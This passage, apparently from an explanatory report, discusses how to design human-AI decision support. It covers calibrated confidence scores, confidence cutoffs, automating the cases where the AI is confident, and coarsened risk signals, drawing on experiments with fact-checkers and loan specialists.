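A designer can fix this by checking how often the AI was right at each level of confidence in past cases, and then either correcting the scores or moving the cutoff. This works as long as answers with higher scores are still more accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, correcting them afterward usually can't help, and the developers have to change the model or its training. Designers also have to repeat the correction when the cases change,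 just as each hospital needed its own threshold for the sepsis score.

Poorly calibrated confidence scores can directly mislead people who see them. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with the help of an AI's answers and confidence scores. Well-calibrated scores raised their accuracy by 20%, but poorly calibrated ones raised it by only 2%. People accepted wrong answers shown with high confidence and rejected correct ones shown with low confidence. A cutoff that hid low-confidence answers would have prevented some of those rejections, but only by hiding correct advice, and it would still have shown the high-confidence wrong answers.

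Calibration may not be the only requirement. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that people can learn more efficiently how best to combine the AI's judgement with their own if the AI's confidence is aligned with theirs. A cutoff gives them less to learn from because it hides the AI's recommendations on cases below it.

### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

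The best design in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) has the AI decide the cases it is confident about and shows people its predictions only on the uncertain ones. This is nearly the reverse of showing advice only above a confidence cutoff.

They worked this out for fact-checking. In the first of two experiments, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements were true or false. Participants could look things up, earned money for correct answers, and saw a calibrated estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers then plotted how often people were right at each probability shown. They argue that this curve alone can predict how well any rule for showing the AI's estimate, hiding it or automating the judgment would work, as long as people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message implies,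 not on its wording.

People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have reached by always following the AI. When the AI rated a statement 50% likely to be true, people were right 62% of the time. But when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by following it.

In these data, the AI should take over once its confidence reaches about 67% to 69%. People working without its predictions were right 68.9% of the time in the second experiment, so the simple rule would have put the cutoff in almost the same place. That cutoff would have decided who judges the case, though, not whether to show advice.

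In the second experiment, each participant judged statements under five designs. The table compares the results with the researchers' predictions from the first.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
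| People judge every case and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge every case and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge every case without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The main gain over showing people everything, 2.6 points, came from not asking them about cases where the AI was confident. This also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Showing them the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made no reliable difference.

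None of the five designs strictly gated advice. The predictions still imply that hiding the uncertain probabilities would reduce performance by at most about 0.3 points, because the two designs with automation differ by that much and hiding accounts for only part of the difference. The design with three rough probabilities comes close to a gate, and it worked as well as showing the exact probabilities. Its middle signal meant that a statement had a 57% chance of being true, which is hardly more useful than no signal when 65% of all statements are true.

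Hiding uncertain predictions would improve accuracy if seeing them made people try much less hard, according to Agarwal and colleagues. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its prediction was 50%, but this hardly affected their accuracy. The researchers cite other settings in which people did better with a less precise AI because they tried harder. A designer can't know in advance whether a loss of effort will noticeably reduce accuracy.

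People underused the confident predictions mostly because they overrated their own knowledge. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. In an earlier study, professional radiologists showed little overconfidence but gave the AI too little weight. Raising a cutoff to make the advice more credible might therefore help radiologists but do little for amateur fact-checkers.

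Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how the best design would change with a newer model. With internet access, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 86.4% of the statements by itself. Under the best design, people would still handle 14% of the cases, compared with 46% with GPT-4o, but they would raise overall accuracy only to 86.7%. If people judged every statement with the model's probability shown, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same one from the old model, which nobody has tested.

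Many organisations can't let software decide, because the law or the public requires a person to. For them, the best design in the experiment showed people the AI's probability, or a rough version of it, for every statement.

Where automation is possible, the best cutoff may depend on what help people get with the remaining cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) combined AI ratings with human ones and found that the best cutoff was 62% confidence when the human raters worked unaided. It then varied the cutoff and the assistance together, since people with better assistance should be able to take over more of the AI's cases. However, some forms of AI assistance slightly lowered the combined accuracy.

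### Calibrated coarsening

Another design gives advice on every case but in less detail. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested it on 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors. They read simplified versions of real loan applications and earned a bonus for approving loans that the borrower had repaid on time and denying the others. One group worked without AI, another saw an AI's risk score, and three saw only whether the score was above a cut point, which was 30%, 50% or 70% depending on the group.

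Hiding the AI's exact score can help because people misuse it. Suppose an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, so approval is the better choice, but the loan specialist gives the AI too little weight and would deny the loan. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50%, the specialist can't tell this applicant from one with a score of 90%, and is more likely to approve both. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cutoff is approximately the score at which someone using only the AI's score would switch from denying to approving. That score is 50% when the bonuses for correctly approving and correctly denying a loan are equal.

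Specialists who saw the signal cut at 50% were 4 points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also outperformed the groups with the other two cut points and decided about 7% faster than those with the exact score. But the design closed only about 40% of the gap between performance with the exact score and the best possible use of the information.

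This looks like evidence against an advice cutoff, because the most useful signal included a plain recommendation even on applicants close to 50%, which a cutoff would hide. The switch-point rule explains why. The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so on a case where the AI had a 55% chance of being right, they could not be expected to do better by themselves. Withholding advice would not have helped at any confidence level, and automation would have beaten every design in the experiment. By contrast, the fact-checkers could look things up, and they were right 62% of the time where the AI was at 50%, so some cases were better left to them.

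Before adding a cutoff, a designer should measure how often people are right without AI on the cases where the AI is least sure. If people do no better than the AI on those cases, a cutoff can only take away useful advice.

The rule also implies a different cutoff for each person. In the worked example, the best cutoff would be 85% for someone who is right 80% of the time unaided, and 65% for someone who is right 60% of the time. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated that setting cutoffs individually would change the cutoff for about 45% of their specialists and raise accuracy by a further 2.5 points, but they have not tested this. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that tailoring their design to individuals would add little. This fits the worked example, where results change little near the best cutoff. The person who is right 80% of the time would lose only one point by using the common cutoff of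 75%.
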